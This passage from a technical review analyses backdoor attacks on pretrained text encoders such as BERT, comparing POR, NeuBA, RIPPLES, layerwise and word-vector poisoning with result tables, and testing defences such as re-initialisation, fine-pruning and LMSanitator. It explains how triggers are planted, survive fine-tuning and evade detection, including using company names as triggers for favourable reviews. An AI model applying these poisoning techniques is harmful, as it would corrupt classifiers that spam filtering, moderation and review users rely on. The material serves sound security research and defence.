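| Clean embeddings, poisoned layers | Poisoned model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean embeddings, poisoned layers | Clean model | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Poisoned embeddings, clean layers | Poisoned model | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Poisoned embeddings, clean layers | Clean model | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The poisoned layers still produce the target vector when they receive a clean model's embeddings. The poisoned embeddings do almost nothing in clean layers. So the link between trigger and target vector sits in the layers, and the trigger's ordinary embedding is enough to set it off. A suspicious user who copied in trusted embeddings would not remove the backdoor. (RIPPLES is different in this respect, because it overwrites the trigger's embedding.)

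Because the backdoor sits in the layers, a rare trigger gets only limited protection from an embedding that fine-tuning hardly changes.

The averages near zero don't necessarily mean that each similarity is near zero. POR-1 includes opposite target vectors, so similarities of 0.5 for one trigger and −0.5 for another would also average to zero. The average of 1.00 is unambiguous because no similarity can exceed 1.

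The swap treats all twelve layers as one block, so it can't show which layers the backdoor relies on. It also can't show whether the backdoor relies on the attention mechanism or on the feed-forward network that follows it, which holds about two-thirds of each layer's weights.

### How the trigger reaches [CLS]

Other tokens can affect the [CLS] vector only through attention, so Shen and colleagues looked at where in the network [CLS] attends to the trigger. They inserted the trigger "uw" into "I love the movie", which flipped the classifier's label. They combined the attention weights from all the heads (parallel attention units) in each layer into a single map.

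BERT splits "uw" into "u" and "##w", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. In the clean model, [CLS] attends mainly to itself in layers 1 to 4 and to no particular token after that. In the poisoned model, [CLS] attends strongly to "u" in layers 7 to 12 and barely to "##w".

Inserting "u" by itself never produced the target vector, however many copies the researchers used, even though the maps alone make "u" look like the real trigger. [CLS] attended to "u" only when "##w" was also present, and "u" attended to "##w" in the first three layers. A plausible reading is that the early layers copy information from "##w" into the vector at "u", and that [CLS] picks up the combined signal from layer 7 onwards. A clean BERT also has to combine word pieces, so the poisoning may have little to do with the early step.

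Shen and colleagues call the piece that [CLS] attends to the "star", the pieces that strengthen it "planets", and the pieces that make no difference "comets". They sorted the pieces of seven triggers in this way:

| Trigger | Star | Planets | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| uw | u | ##w | – |
| serendipity | ##end | ser, ##ip | ##ity |
| Descartes | ##car | des or ##tes | – |
| Fermat | ##rma | fe | ##t |
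| Lagrange | ##gra | la or ##nge | – |
| Les Misérables | misérable | ##s | Les |
| Don Quixote | don or ##ote | qui and ##x | – |

The effective trigger is therefore not always the exact string the attacker planted. "Fermat" should work without its final "t", and "Descartes" without either its beginning or its end. The planets also make accidental activation less likely. Lower-case BERT strips accents, so the key word in "Les Misérables" becomes the ordinary word "miserable", which must appear in many bad reviews.

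A result from Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that the pieces of a trigger word have to act together. They planted whole words, including "Descartes", "Fermat" and "Lagrange", then searched for single tokens that set off the backdoor. The search detected the encoders poisoned with NeuBA but not those poisoned with POR. A failed search doesn't prove that no such token exists, but the difference makes sense because POR's clean-text loss penalises a response to "##car" in other words, and NeuBA has no equivalent term.

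The explanation of how planets increase attention to their star is weaker. In layer 11 of the poisoned model, the four pieces of "Don Quixote" have vectors similar to one another and to the [CLS] vector. Shen and colleagues believe that the planets make the star more similar to [CLS], which then attends to it more. But the attention could instead cause the similarity. If [CLS] has been attending to the trigger since layer 7, its vector should have become more like the trigger's by layer 11. Attention also doesn't compare these vectors directly, since each head first multiplies them by its own trained matrices.

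The maps have a more general limitation. In each head, the [CLS] position receives the sum

Σⱼ aⱼ · rⱼ

where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j and rⱼ is a vector that the head computes from that token. The maps show only aⱼ. A token with a high weight contributes little if its rⱼ is small, and the network after the attention step may do most of the work of turning the signal into the target vector. Shen and colleagues call the manipulation of attention scores the leading factor in the attack's success, but maps from one sentence template and one poisoned encoder can't establish that. They could have tested it by blocking attention from [CLS] to "u" in layers 7 to 12 and checking whether the target vector disappeared. Their tests with missing pieces are better evidence, because they change the input and observe the result.

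*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) studied attention in sentiment classifiers with label-targeted backdoors. In one example, a head that attends to "brilliant" in a clean review switches to the trigger word "entirely" when that word is present. Lyu calls this "attention focus drifting" and found that attention in the affected heads consistently became more concentrated when a trigger was present.

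Lyu also removed drifting heads at different layers and measured how much accuracy on triggered texts improved. In another experiment, Lyu added a training loss that pushes some heads to attend to the trigger, which made ten existing attacks more effective in almost all the settings tested. These interventions are better evidence that attention to a trigger helps a backdoor work. However, the attacks tested train a classifier to output a particular label, so the same heads may not matter when the attacker trains an encoder towards a fixed vector.

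### Where the triggered outputs lie

The outputs are easier to interpret than the attention maps, because the classification head reads them directly. Zhao and colleagues took a clean BERT and a poisoned one, before any fine-tuning, and measured within each model how similar its outputs for different texts were, using average cosine similarity:

| Encoder | Clean texts with each other | Triggered texts with each other | Clean with triggered |
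|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Poisoned | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The last column apparently compares each text with its own triggered version, which would explain why 0.97 is so much higher than 0.65. Inserting the trigger word barely changes a clean encoder's output, but it rotates the poisoned encoder's output by almost 90 degrees and makes the outputs for different texts nearly indistinguishable.

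A rough calculation shows how much of the original text is left. Suppose each output is the sum of a part that all the texts share and a part specific to the text, and suppose the specific parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. If all the specific parts have the same length, and ρ is that length divided by the length of the shared part, then:

cosine similarity = 1 / (1 + ρ²)

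A similarity of 0.65 gives a ρ of about 0.73, and 0.99 gives about 0.1. The trigger therefore shrinks the text-specific part from roughly three-quarters of the shared part to a tenth. Only the text-specific part could give two triggered texts different labels, so the backdoor starts with a comfortable margin, at least when the target vector isn't close to a boundary of the head.

The low similarity to clean text doesn't come from averaging opposite vectors, because it also appears when six POR-1 triggers in BERT are measured separately. For each trigger, triggered texts had a similarity between −0.03 and 0.17 to clean texts and above 0.999 to each other. Texts containing "housemates", an ordinary word that the attackers had not planted, had a similarity of 0.93 to clean texts and 0.72 to each other.

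Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison by inserting 200 random ordinary words, one at a time, into a single film-review sentence. The outputs stayed close together, but inserting a planted trigger moved the output far from the others. Several detectors rely on this pattern.

These measurements are of the encoder as the attacker released it. In Zhao and colleagues' plot of a POR-poisoned BERT after training on SST-2, the triggered texts still form a separate cluster, and all have the same label.

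The cluster need not be centred on the attacker's target vector. The outputs Wei and colleagues measured matched the target's signs but not its exact values. After prompt-tuning, usually more than 90% of the signs still matched. If every entry is +1 or −1 and one in ten has the wrong sign, the cosine similarity to the target is only 0.8. The outputs for triggered texts can therefore be much more similar to one another than to the target.

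For a single trigger, this doesn't matter as long as the cluster stays within one of the classification head's decision regions. The signs matter more when an attacker plants opposite vectors to reach opposite labels. If most of the signs stay the same, the two clusters remain on roughly opposite sides.

Wei and colleagues also inserted two triggers, "qt" and "pt", into the same text. The output looked like the sum of the two target vectors. With four blocks of entries, for example, the targets (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1, −1) add up to (+2, 0, 0, −2), which points in a different direction from either target. Six triggers would give 15 such pairs, which an attacker might use to reach labels that no single trigger produces. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining triggers for tasks with many classes but didn't test the idea.

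Poisoning can also create triggers by accident. When Zhao and colleagues searched poisoned encoders for suspicious words and tokens, only about 53% of those they flagged were triggers they had planted. They attribute the others to training on several triggers at once, which causes some unplanted words to produce outputs like those of combined triggers. Such words can't be very common in ordinary text, or the poisoned encoders would have much lower accuracy on clean text.

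### Resetting the top of the encoder

If a backdoor sits in one part of the network, replacing that part with random numbers before fine-tuning should remove it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a BERT poisoned with NeuBA. They reset the pooler, the last layer, or both, and found that resetting the pooler alone was the best defence:

| Label produced by the trigger | ASR before reset | ASR after reset |
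|---|---|---|
| SST-2, positive | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| SST-2, negative | 93.0% | 7.2% |
| OLID, toxic | 99.9% | 26.6% |
| OLID, not toxic | 91.9% | 75.9% |
| Enron, spam | 99.2% | 26.7% |
| Enron, not spam | 92.5% | 1.9% |

Scores on clean text changed by at most half a point. The 7.2% and 1.9% are about what an unpoisoned classifier would produce through ordinary mistakes, so the backdoor was effectively gone for those two labels.

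Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT stores the backdoor mainly in its top layers. Their results point more specifically to the pooler, which sits above all twelve layers. They judged resetting the pooler alone to be the best defence, but resetting the last layer as well should have worked better if that layer had held much of the backdoor. However, they may have judged defences partly by clean accuracy, which would weaken this inference.

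A constant raw [CLS] vector gives a constant output from any pooler, even a random one. The large drop in ASR therefore suggests that the raw vectors varied and that the original pooler mapped them to similar outputs. This would happen if NeuBA's poisoning loss acts on the pooler's output. Alternatively, a random pooler may cause fine-tuning to change the encoder more, making the triggered outputs vary more.

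The experiment also makes it more credible that a missing pooler explains the weak results Shen and colleagues got from the released NeuBA model. Loading a checkpoint without pooler weights has the same effect as a reset. In the table above, the reset cut the average ASR on SST-2 from 96.5% to 32.6%, and Shen and colleagues measured 31.0% on the released model. The last two figures are close partly by luck, because the two teams scored the triggers differently.

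Re-initialisation did far less against POR. Zhao and colleagues applied it to BERT and report these ASRs before and after:

| Dataset | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.9% → 39.7% | 100% → 99.0% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| IMDB | 11.2% → 10.6% | 99.5% → 92.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |
| OLID | 87.9% → 96.7% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.9% |
| Twitter | 26.9% → 13.7% | 98.3% → 83.6% | 99.7% → 100% |
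| Enron | 31.5% → 13.8% | 58.6% → 71.1% | 35.4% → 18.9% |
| Ling-Spam | 40.9% → 28.4% | 98.5% → 79.4% | 98.1% → 44.6% |
| SST-5 | 74.5% → 74.7% | 100% → 91.9% | 100% → 97.8% |
| AGNews | 34.8% → 19.1% | 78.0% → 77.6% | 91.4% → 77.6% |
| Yelp | 23.8% → 18.8% | 80.1% → 83.1% | 95.4% → 88.5% |

Zhao and colleagues don't specify which reset produced these figures. Their appendix lists resets of the last layer, the pooler and combinations of the two, but the results have only one row for each attack. The figures therefore don't establish that POR sits deeper in the network than NeuBA.

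The interpretation depends on which parts they reset. If they replaced only the pooler, POR's survival means the raw [CLS] vectors of triggered texts were already nearly constant. If they also replaced the last layer, the signal must have been strong by the eleventh layer, which would fit the attention from [CLS] to "u" that starts at layer 7. If they replaced only the last layer, the original pooler was still in place, so the result is little evidence of its role.

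Several ASRs also rose after the reset, including NeuBA's on OLID and POR-1's on Enron. Removing part of a backdoor shouldn't strengthen it, so differences between fine-tuning runs probably account for some of the changes. But the gap between the attacks is large on SST-2, where NeuBA lost almost half of its ASR and POR-1 still succeeded 98.95% of the time. If the team reset both the same way, POR depended less on the replaced weights than NeuBA did in that test.

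## Comparison with weight poisoning aimed at a known task

NeuBA and POR require no knowledge of the victim's task, but the attacker can't decide in advance which label a trigger will produce. An earlier attack by Kurita and colleagues lets the attacker choose the label, but only if they know the task. For example, an attacker who knows that the victim will build a sentiment classifier decides that "cf" should produce the label "positive" and trains the encoder with that label. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), a paper on defences, still assumes a similar attacker, who has partial knowledge of the task but no access to the victim's data.

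Kurita and colleagues test two levels of attacker knowledge. With full data knowledge, the attacker has the victim's own training set, which is realistic if the victim uses a public benchmark. At the second level, the attacker has only proxy data from a similar task, such as product reviews when the victim classifies film reviews. In both cases, the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning rate or optimiser.

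### Poisoning weights that someone else will fine-tune

Let L_P be the loss on triggered texts, which is low when the classifier gives them the target label. Let L_FT be the user's ordinary training loss, and let FT(θ) be the weights that the user ends up with after fine-tuning from θ. The attacker wants to publish the weights

θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ))

Fine-tuning is itself a minimisation, so this is one optimisation problem nested inside another:

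θ_P = arg min L_P(arg min L_FT(θ))

Solving it directly is impractical. The attacker would have to run a complete fine-tuning to evaluate a single candidate θ, and to improve θ they would have to work out how the fine-tuned result depends on it.

The simple alternative is to minimise L_P alone. Kurita and colleagues call this baseline BadNet, as do Zhang and colleagues in the NeuBA paper. Fine-tuning may erase the backdoor, or the poisoning may damage the encoder so much that the user's classifier performs badly.

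RIPPLe, short for "restricted inner product poison learning", approximates the nested problem by looking one step ahead. The user's first training step, at learning rate η, changes the weights by −η∇L_FT. To first order, the poisoning loss then changes by:

L_P(θ − η∇L_FT) − L_P(θ) ≈ −η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The user's step strengthens the backdoor when the dot product of the two gradients is positive, meaning they point in broadly the same direction, and weakens it when the dot product is negative. For example, suppose the encoder has two weights and ∇L_P is (1, 2). If ∇L_FT is (1, −1), the dot product is −1, and a step with η = 0.1 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.1. If ∇L_FT is (1, 1), the dot product is 3, and a step with the same η lowers the poisoning loss by about 0.3.

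RIPPLe therefore adds a penalty for opposed gradients:

L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

In the example, the penalty is λ when the dot product is −1 and zero when it is 3. An attacker who has only proxy data computes ∇L_FT on that data. The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives of both losses. Kurita and colleagues treat ∇L_FT as a constant, which reduces the computation and did not hurt results in their preliminary tests.

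This is closely related to the earlier formula for how a training step moves a triggered output. POR and NeuBA have no loss term for the interaction between fine-tuning and the backdoor, so their backdoors' survival depends on that interaction happening to be weak. RIPPLe trains against the interaction, which is possible only because the attacker can estimate the user's gradient.

The penalty can help the training find better weights, but it can't guarantee that fine-tuning won't weaken the backdoor. It accounts for only the first step of fine-tuning, while three passes through SST-2 in batches of 32 take about 6,300 steps. It also shrinks as the poisoning succeeds, because ∇L_P approaches zero once the classifier gives nearly every triggered text the target label with high confidence.

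### Embedding surgery

Kurita and colleagues add a second technique, embedding surgery, which gives the trigger a better starting vector. It has three steps:

1. Find ten words that indicate the target class. A logistic regression predicts the label from the words in each text and so gives every word a weight. With proxy data, the attacker adjusts the weights to favour common words, which are more likely to mean the same thing in the victim's texts.
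2. Fine-tune a clean model on the available data and average the ten words' input vectors.
3. Replace the trigger's input vector with this average, then run RIPPLe.

The combination is called RIPPLES, where the final S stands for surgery. On IMDb reviews the ten words are "great", "excellent", "wonderful", "best", "perfect", "7", "fun", "well", "amazing" and "loved". The "7" presumably comes from scores out of ten. A trigger such as "cf" therefore starts as a generic word of praise, and the poisoning only has to make it outweigh everything else in the review. The vector should also change little during fine-tuning if the trigger is rare in the user's data.

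The idea works less well for spam, because no small set of words marks ordinary email everywhere. On Enron, the procedure picks pieces of the company's name, the first names "vince" and "louise", and "2001". On Ling-Spam, it picks "language", "linguistics" and several punctuation marks. Neither set would be a strong sign of legitimate mail at another company.

### Results with the real data and with proxy data

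The table below gives the label flip rate, Kurita and colleagues' version of ASR, for BERT fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.00002 with a batch size of 32. The last column shows accuracy for SST-2 and macro F1 for the other two tasks. A clean BERT scored 92.9, 80.2 and 99.0 on the three tasks.

| Victim's task | Poisoning data | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES | Clean score, RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
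| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.3 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 92.2 |
| OLID | OLID | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 79.3 |
| OLID | Jigsaw | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% | 80.7 |
| Enron | Enron | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% | 98.8 |
| Enron | Ling-Spam | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% | 68.8 |

Sentiment classification was easy to attack. RIPPLES and BadNet also reached 100% on SST-2 with Yelp or Amazon reviews as the proxy. BadNet had trouble only when the proxy was IMDb.

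On Enron, BadNet's 97% is useless to an attacker because the filter's clean F1 was only 41, and any user would have discarded it. The 60.5% that RIPPLES achieved with proxy data has the same problem, with a clean F1 of 68.8. The only usable result is the 57.8% achieved with the victim's own data, and it took thirty trigger words per email chain. Kurita and colleagues suggest that a trigger can't easily override the strong signals in spam, such as repeated get-rich-quick offers.

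RIPPLe without the surgery flipped 0.4% of Enron spam, the same as a clean model. In that experiment, the penalty's usual weight, λ = 0.1, stopped the model from learning the backdoor, so Kurita and colleagues reduced it to 0.00001.

RIPPLES is also sensitive to the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 8, its flip rate on SST-2 fell to 63.1% with the real data and to between 50.0% and 55.8% with the three proxies, compared with 6.3% for a clean model. The learning rate caused most of the drop. Raising it alone lowered the flip rate to 65.0%, while reducing the batch size alone left it at 99.7%. Using the higher learning rate for poisoning as well didn't help. The flip rate stayed higher on toxicity detection, at 82% to 100%.

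Users who happened to choose these settings would weaken the attack. The settings also slightly lowered the clean model's accuracy, from 92.9% to 90.9%.

Some of the remaining flips may have little to do with the poisoning. Under the same harsh settings, embedding surgery without poisoning flipped 30% to 39% of negative sentences, presumably because inserting a word that the model treats as "excellent" makes a short review more positive. Surgery after RIPPLe did no better, at 26% to 38%, so surgery seems useful mainly as a starting point for training. The full method, RIPPLES, also didn't always flip the most sentences. With Amazon reviews as the proxy, BadNet plus surgery flipped slightly more, at 57.2%.

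Choosing the label lets an attacker favour a particular company. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers for positive sentiment. With full data knowledge and the milder fine-tuning settings, the model classified every negative SST-2 sentence as positive when a company name was inserted, and clean accuracy was 92%. A company could use this to get favourable automated reviews of its products. A POR trigger would be unreliable for this purpose, since the random seed might make the company's name produce "negative".

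### Layerwise poisoning

RIPPLES computes its loss at the top of the encoder, so training has most reason to change the upper layers, which are also the ones that fine-tuning changes most. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, by Linyang Li and colleagues, tries to plant the backdoor lower down. The method takes the [CLS] vector after every layer, passes each one through the same linear head, and adds up the losses:

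L = Σᵢ [L_P(F(Ĥⁱ), target label) + L_FT(F(Hⁱ), true label)]

Here Hⁱ is the [CLS] vector of a clean text after layer i, Ĥⁱ is the same vector for a triggered text, and F is the shared head. (The paper swaps the two vectors, which contradicts its own definitions and must be a mistake.) When the trigger is present, even the first layer now has to produce a [CLS] vector from which the head can predict the target label.

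The main test on SST-2 used a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the rate at which RIPPLES succeeded. Layerwise poisoning still flipped 56.5% of the texts, compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe, 12.0% for BadNet and 8.9% for a clean model. Li and colleagues compared their method with RIPPLe rather than the full RIPPLES because they considered it unfair to include embedding surgery. The deeper backdoor reduced accuracy on clean text to 89.5%, three points below the clean model's.

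Probing the fine-tuned model supported the explanation, because the trigger still strongly affected the [CLS] vectors in the lower layers and its effect faded only in the top few. This would also explain the high learning rate's effect on RIPPLES, if larger updates mostly overwrite the top layers.

Li and colleagues also tried pairs of words, such as "cf" and "bb", as triggers. An extra loss term trains the model to ignore either word alone, which makes the trigger harder to find by checking the vocabulary one word at a time. When the attacker had the victim's data, pairs flipped 72.4% of Enron texts, compared with 48.4% for single words. Li and colleagues suspect that learning the connection between two words makes the backdoor harder to erase.

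### Poisoning a single word vector

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, start from a model that can already perform the task and change only the trigger's input vector, leaving all the layers as they were. They use gradient descent to adjust the vector's 768 numbers until texts with the trigger receive the target label. After each step, they rescale the vector to its original length so that it looks less unusual.

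For text without the trigger, every value the published model computes is the same as before the attack. The clean-text losses in POR and RIPPLES can only approximate this. However, the trigger needs its own vocabulary entry. Shen and colleagues list "cf" as a single BERT token, so when Wei and colleagues say that BERT splits it in two, they may be referring to a different vocabulary.

The backdoor survived fine-tuning even when the attacker had only short texts to work with. Yang and colleagues poisoned models using SST-2 sentences, fine-tuned them on full-length IMDb reviews, and inserted one trigger per 100 words:

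| Method | ASR on IMDb | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 8.65% | 93.40% |
| BadNet | 34.60% | 93.78% |
| RIPPLES | 98.21% | 88.59% |
| One word vector | 98.33% | 93.70% |

RIPPLES did almost as well on attack success but lost nearly five points of accuracy. When the victim's task was SST-2, the single-vector attack succeeded 100% of the time, whether the attacker had SST-2 or IMDb data.

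Yang and colleagues also describe a "data-free" version, which inserts the trigger into Wikipedia sentences instead of task data. This version still depends on the task, because the training signal is a task label and the attacker needs a classifier that already assigns that label. The experiments with this version attack a finished classifier that the victim uses as it is, so they don't show that the backdoor survives further fine-tuning.

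Changing a few weights to plant a backdoor is now common for larger models too. The survey *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) discusses RIPPLES and layerwise poisoning alongside BadEdit, which uses model editing to plant backdoors without full retraining.

### POR against RIPPLES

Shen and colleagues compared their five single-trigger POR models directly with RIPPLES. They poisoned five RIPPLES models with SST-2 data, using the same triggers ("cf", "tq", "mn", "bb" and "mb"), and fine-tuned them on the same nine datasets. The average insertion counts (E) were:

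| Dataset | Task | POR | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazon | Sentiment | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| Yelp | Sentiment | 1.29 | 3.27 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 1.53 | 4.03 |
| OLID | Abuse | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Jigsaw | Abuse | 1.54 | 2.33 |
| Twitter | Abuse | 1.14 | 6.27 |
| Enron | Spam | 5.02 | 9.30 |
| Ling-Spam | Spam | 6.17 | 8.85 |

POR transferred better than RIPPLES to every dataset other than SST-2, with the widest gap on Twitter. Six inserted triggers make up a large share of a typical post, so without a clean BERT for comparison, it isn't clear that the RIPPLES backdoor had any effect there.

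The three other sentiment datasets are more informative because they share the task RIPPLES was built for. E rose steadily with text length, from 2.35 on Amazon reviews to 4.03 on IMDB, which suggests that a backdoor trained on short sentences works less well on long reviews. POR, which trains on Wikipedia passages, hardly had this problem.

On Amazon, E varied less between triggers for RIPPLES (2.28 to 2.40 across all five) than for POR (1.00 to 1.79). Embedding surgery probably explains RIPPLES's uniformity, since it starts every trigger from the same replacement vector. Some of POR's failures don't show in its averages. On Ling-Spam, its "bb" needed 9.73 copies, more than any RIPPLES trigger, while its "mb" needed only 2.85.

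The experiment shows that POR transfers better than RIPPLES to tasks other than the one used for poisoning. It can't show which attack is stronger when the attacker knows the task, because only SST-2 tests this, and both methods scored the lowest possible E there, 1.00. A fairer test would use RIPPLES to poison a separate model for each task, or fine-tune both models on SST-2 at increasing learning rates to see which backdoor fails first.

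Comparing numbers across papers doesn't settle the question. Kurita and colleagues found that RIPPLES poisoned on Enron's own data failed on 42% of spam even with thirty trigger words. That implies an average E above 13, yet Shen and colleagues measured 9.30 for RIPPLES poisoned on film reviews. It would be strange if film reviews worked better than Enron's own data. The two teams fine-tuned on different amounts of data, and Kurita and colleagues tested only whether spam passed as ordinary mail, whereas Shen and colleagues counted flips to whatever label the trigger produced. Shen and colleagues may also have left texts that never flipped out of their average.

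Published results differ on how well label-based attacks transfer. Du and colleagues planted six such attacks using SST-2 and found that they rarely transferred to other tasks, even to IMDb. Only layerwise poisoning transferred effectively, and it still did worse than their method, UOR. These results are hard to reconcile with the 98% that Yang and colleagues report from SST-2 to IMDb for both RIPPLES and the single word vector.

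The number of triggers per text may account for part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on IMDB after poisoning with SST-2 and raised the number of insertions from one to ten. The flip rate rose from 15.0% to 55.7% for layerwise poisoning, but only from 11.5% to 17.5% for RIPPLe without surgery. Those runs used a very high learning rate of 0.0001, which would have weakened every attack.

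### Five differences

| | Task-aware weight poisoning | NeuBA and POR |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | The task, and usually labelled data from it or a similar one | No task knowledge, but the attacker must guess which output the head reads |
| What the trigger is tied to | A label | A vector |
| Who chooses the label | The attacker, before release | Nobody; the attacker finds it by testing the deployed classifier |
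| Reach across tasks | Strongest on the poisoned task and close relatives | Any classifier that reads the poisoned output |
| What defeats it | A different task or a high learning rate; for a single word vector, restoring that vector | Large amounts of new clean data; for NeuBA, also a high learning rate or, for some labels, a new pooler |

A RIPPLES attacker can choose the label even though the head is new and random in both attacks. This is probably because label-based poisoning moves triggered texts to where the encoder puts positive ones. Any head that learns to recognise positive reviews will then label those texts positive, whatever its initial weights. A POR target vector isn't tied to any of the task's classes, so its label depends on how fine-tuning happens to turn out.

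The difference is more obvious when there are multiple labels. Yang and colleagues gave each of the five SST-5 ratings its own trigger, and every trigger produced its assigned rating almost 100% of the time, although they didn't fine-tune the model afterwards. When Du and colleagues planted six POR triggers in BERT and then fine-tuned it on SST-5, the triggers produced only three of the five ratings.

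The reliance on meaning also limits which tasks a label-based attack can target, because a topic classifier has no "positive" class. The backdoor can still affect such a classifier, as the earlier experiment with "Trump" and the encyclopedia categories showed. The attacker gets a fixed label but doesn't choose it, much as with POR.

In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang and colleagues treat this spillover as a problem for the attacker, because a topic classifier that files political news under "Sports" would make users suspicious. They reduced it by training the sentiment backdoor together with four other tasks in which triggered texts kept their correct labels. They then tested the encoder on tasks that weren't among the four. On e-commerce texts, the trigger's effect on the distribution of predicted labels, measured by KL divergence (zero means no change), fell from 0.964 to 0.001, while the attack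 on sentiment still succeeded 99.75% of the time. An attacker who knows the task can therefore keep a backdoor from affecting other tasks, which is the opposite of what POR aims for.

Poisoning with data from the wrong task can also lower clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues took a classifier that judges whether a passage answers a question and poisoned all its weights with data for detecting duplicate questions. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, but clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 48.2%. POR avoids this risk by training the encoder to imitate a clean copy of itself instead of training it on a task.

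The defences in the table's last row come from separate experiments, so we can't tell from them which family is easier to remove. The clearest contrast is in the input vectors. Before the victim fine-tunes the model, restoring the trigger's original vector would completely undo the attack by Yang and colleagues, because the attack changes nothing else. By contrast, the embedding swap described earlier left POR intact.

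### When each attack makes sense

Task-aware poisoning suits an attacker with a particular victim or outcome in mind. Someone who wants a classifier to treat a company's name as praise needs the trigger to produce the right label from the start. An attacker using POR must query the victim's classifier to learn which label a trigger produces, and that may not be possible. A task-aware attacker can anticipate the task by publishing a checkpoint advertised for sentiment analysis or toxicity detection, since most people who download it will use it for that. The attacker can get labeled examples from public datasets.

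Of these three attacks, changing a single word vector looks hardest to notice from accuracy alone, and layerwise poisoning has the best evidence that it survives fine-tuning at a high learning rate. RIPPLES is the most influential but is no longer the strongest by either measure.

POR suits an attacker who wants many victims and doesn't much care who they are. One poisoned copy of a general-purpose encoder can reach spam filters, review classifiers and abuse detectors, including ones for which the attacker has no data. The attacker can't choose which label a trigger produces, but this matters little for a two-label filter that anyone can send messages to. If the classifier has ten topic labels and the attacker has no access to it, the attack would mostly cause random errors.

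## Tests of detection and removal

### Pruning and distillation

A user who suspects a backdoor can try to disable it without knowing the trigger. Fine-pruning removes neurons, meaning individual entries in the outputs of the encoder's sublayers. The user runs clean text through the model and removes the neurons that respond least, hoping that some of them respond only to a trigger. The user then fine-tunes the model again to recover lost accuracy.

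Zhang and colleagues tried this on a NeuBA-poisoned BERT that they had already fine-tuned, pruning both the attention and the feed-forward sublayers. They also tried neural attention distillation, in which a second model, the teacher, guides the fine-tuning. An extra loss pulls the poisoned model's attention weights towards the teacher's. The attack success rates (ASRs) were:

| Label produced by the trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | Distillation |
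|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, positive | 100.0% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| SST-2, negative | 93.0% | 12.5% | 99.7% |
| OLID, toxic | 99.9% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| OLID, not toxic | 91.9% | 44.6% | 62.6% |
| Enron, spam | 99.2% | 2.1% | 100.0% |
| Enron, not spam | 92.5% | 2.0% | 98.6% |

Fine-pruning almost removed the backdoor on SST-2 and Enron, and it lowered performance on clean text by at most 1.2 points. The 44.6% attack success rate on OLID partly reflects ordinary errors, because a clean BERT already misses about 30% of offensive tweets. Distillation had no useful effect on SST-2 or Enron. One likely reason is that the training used only clean text, so the extra loss never compared how the two models attend to a trigger.

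Fine-pruning would probably work less well for a real user than it did in the tests. Zhang's team tried removing between 10% and 60% of the neurons on each dataset and chose the share that resisted NeuBA well while preserving accuracy. Measuring resistance requires the triggers, which a user doesn't have.

The POR paper reports the opposite result. Its triggers still worked at a pruning rate of 30%, although accuracy had fallen from 98.35% to 89.45%. Such a large loss suggests that the model wasn't fine-tuned after pruning, but that doesn't explain why the triggers survived.

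In a third test, Zhao and colleagues applied the same procedure to both attacks. They pruned BERT according to neuron activity and then fine-tuned it, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any dataset. Pruning brought NeuBA's ASR to within ten points of a clean BERT's on eight of nine datasets, although NeuBA had little effect on some of them to begin with. On SST-2, where NeuBA did have an effect, its ASR fell from 75.9% to 14.6%. POR-1's ASR fell only from 100% to 48.0% on SST-2 and from 100% to 98.4% on OLID, and it stayed about 40 points or more above the clean baseline on seven datasets. Pruning removed POR-1 completely only on Ling-Spam.

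The choice of attack therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement. Pruning works fairly well against NeuBA but is unreliable against POR, even when followed by fine-tuning. POR's backdoor may depend on neurons that also process ordinary text, which a method that removes only neurons barely activated by such text would leave in place. Nobody appears to have checked this directly.

### Searching for the target vector

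A user can check whether an encoder has a backdoor before altering it. Older detectors for text models look for the trigger words, but words are discrete, so a search can't move gradually from one to the next. Wei and colleagues ran one such detector, PICCOLO, on classifiers built from 12 POR-poisoned encoders, and it found none of the true triggers. Their method, LMSanitator, looks for the target vector instead. It needs only some clean sentences (2,000 in their experiments) and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged.

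The search uses two frozen copies of the encoder and gives both the same clean texts. In one copy, it inserts seven extra vectors at a random place among the token vectors. These don't have to correspond to real words, so gradient descent can adjust them freely. With the default settings, the search minimises:

L = −MSE(F, F₀) + L_div + 0.5 · L_P

F is the output with the extra vectors and F₀ is the output without them. The first term rewards a large distance between F and F₀. The second, L_div, is low when the outputs for different texts are similar. Many unusual inputs can disturb an encoder's output, but a trigger also makes the outputs for different texts similar.

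The last term, L_P, is meant to keep the search away from vectors it has already found. When Wei and colleagues tested the term on a BERT-base encoder, LMSanitator found three different vectors after 53 restarts with it, but only two after 1,000 restarts without it.

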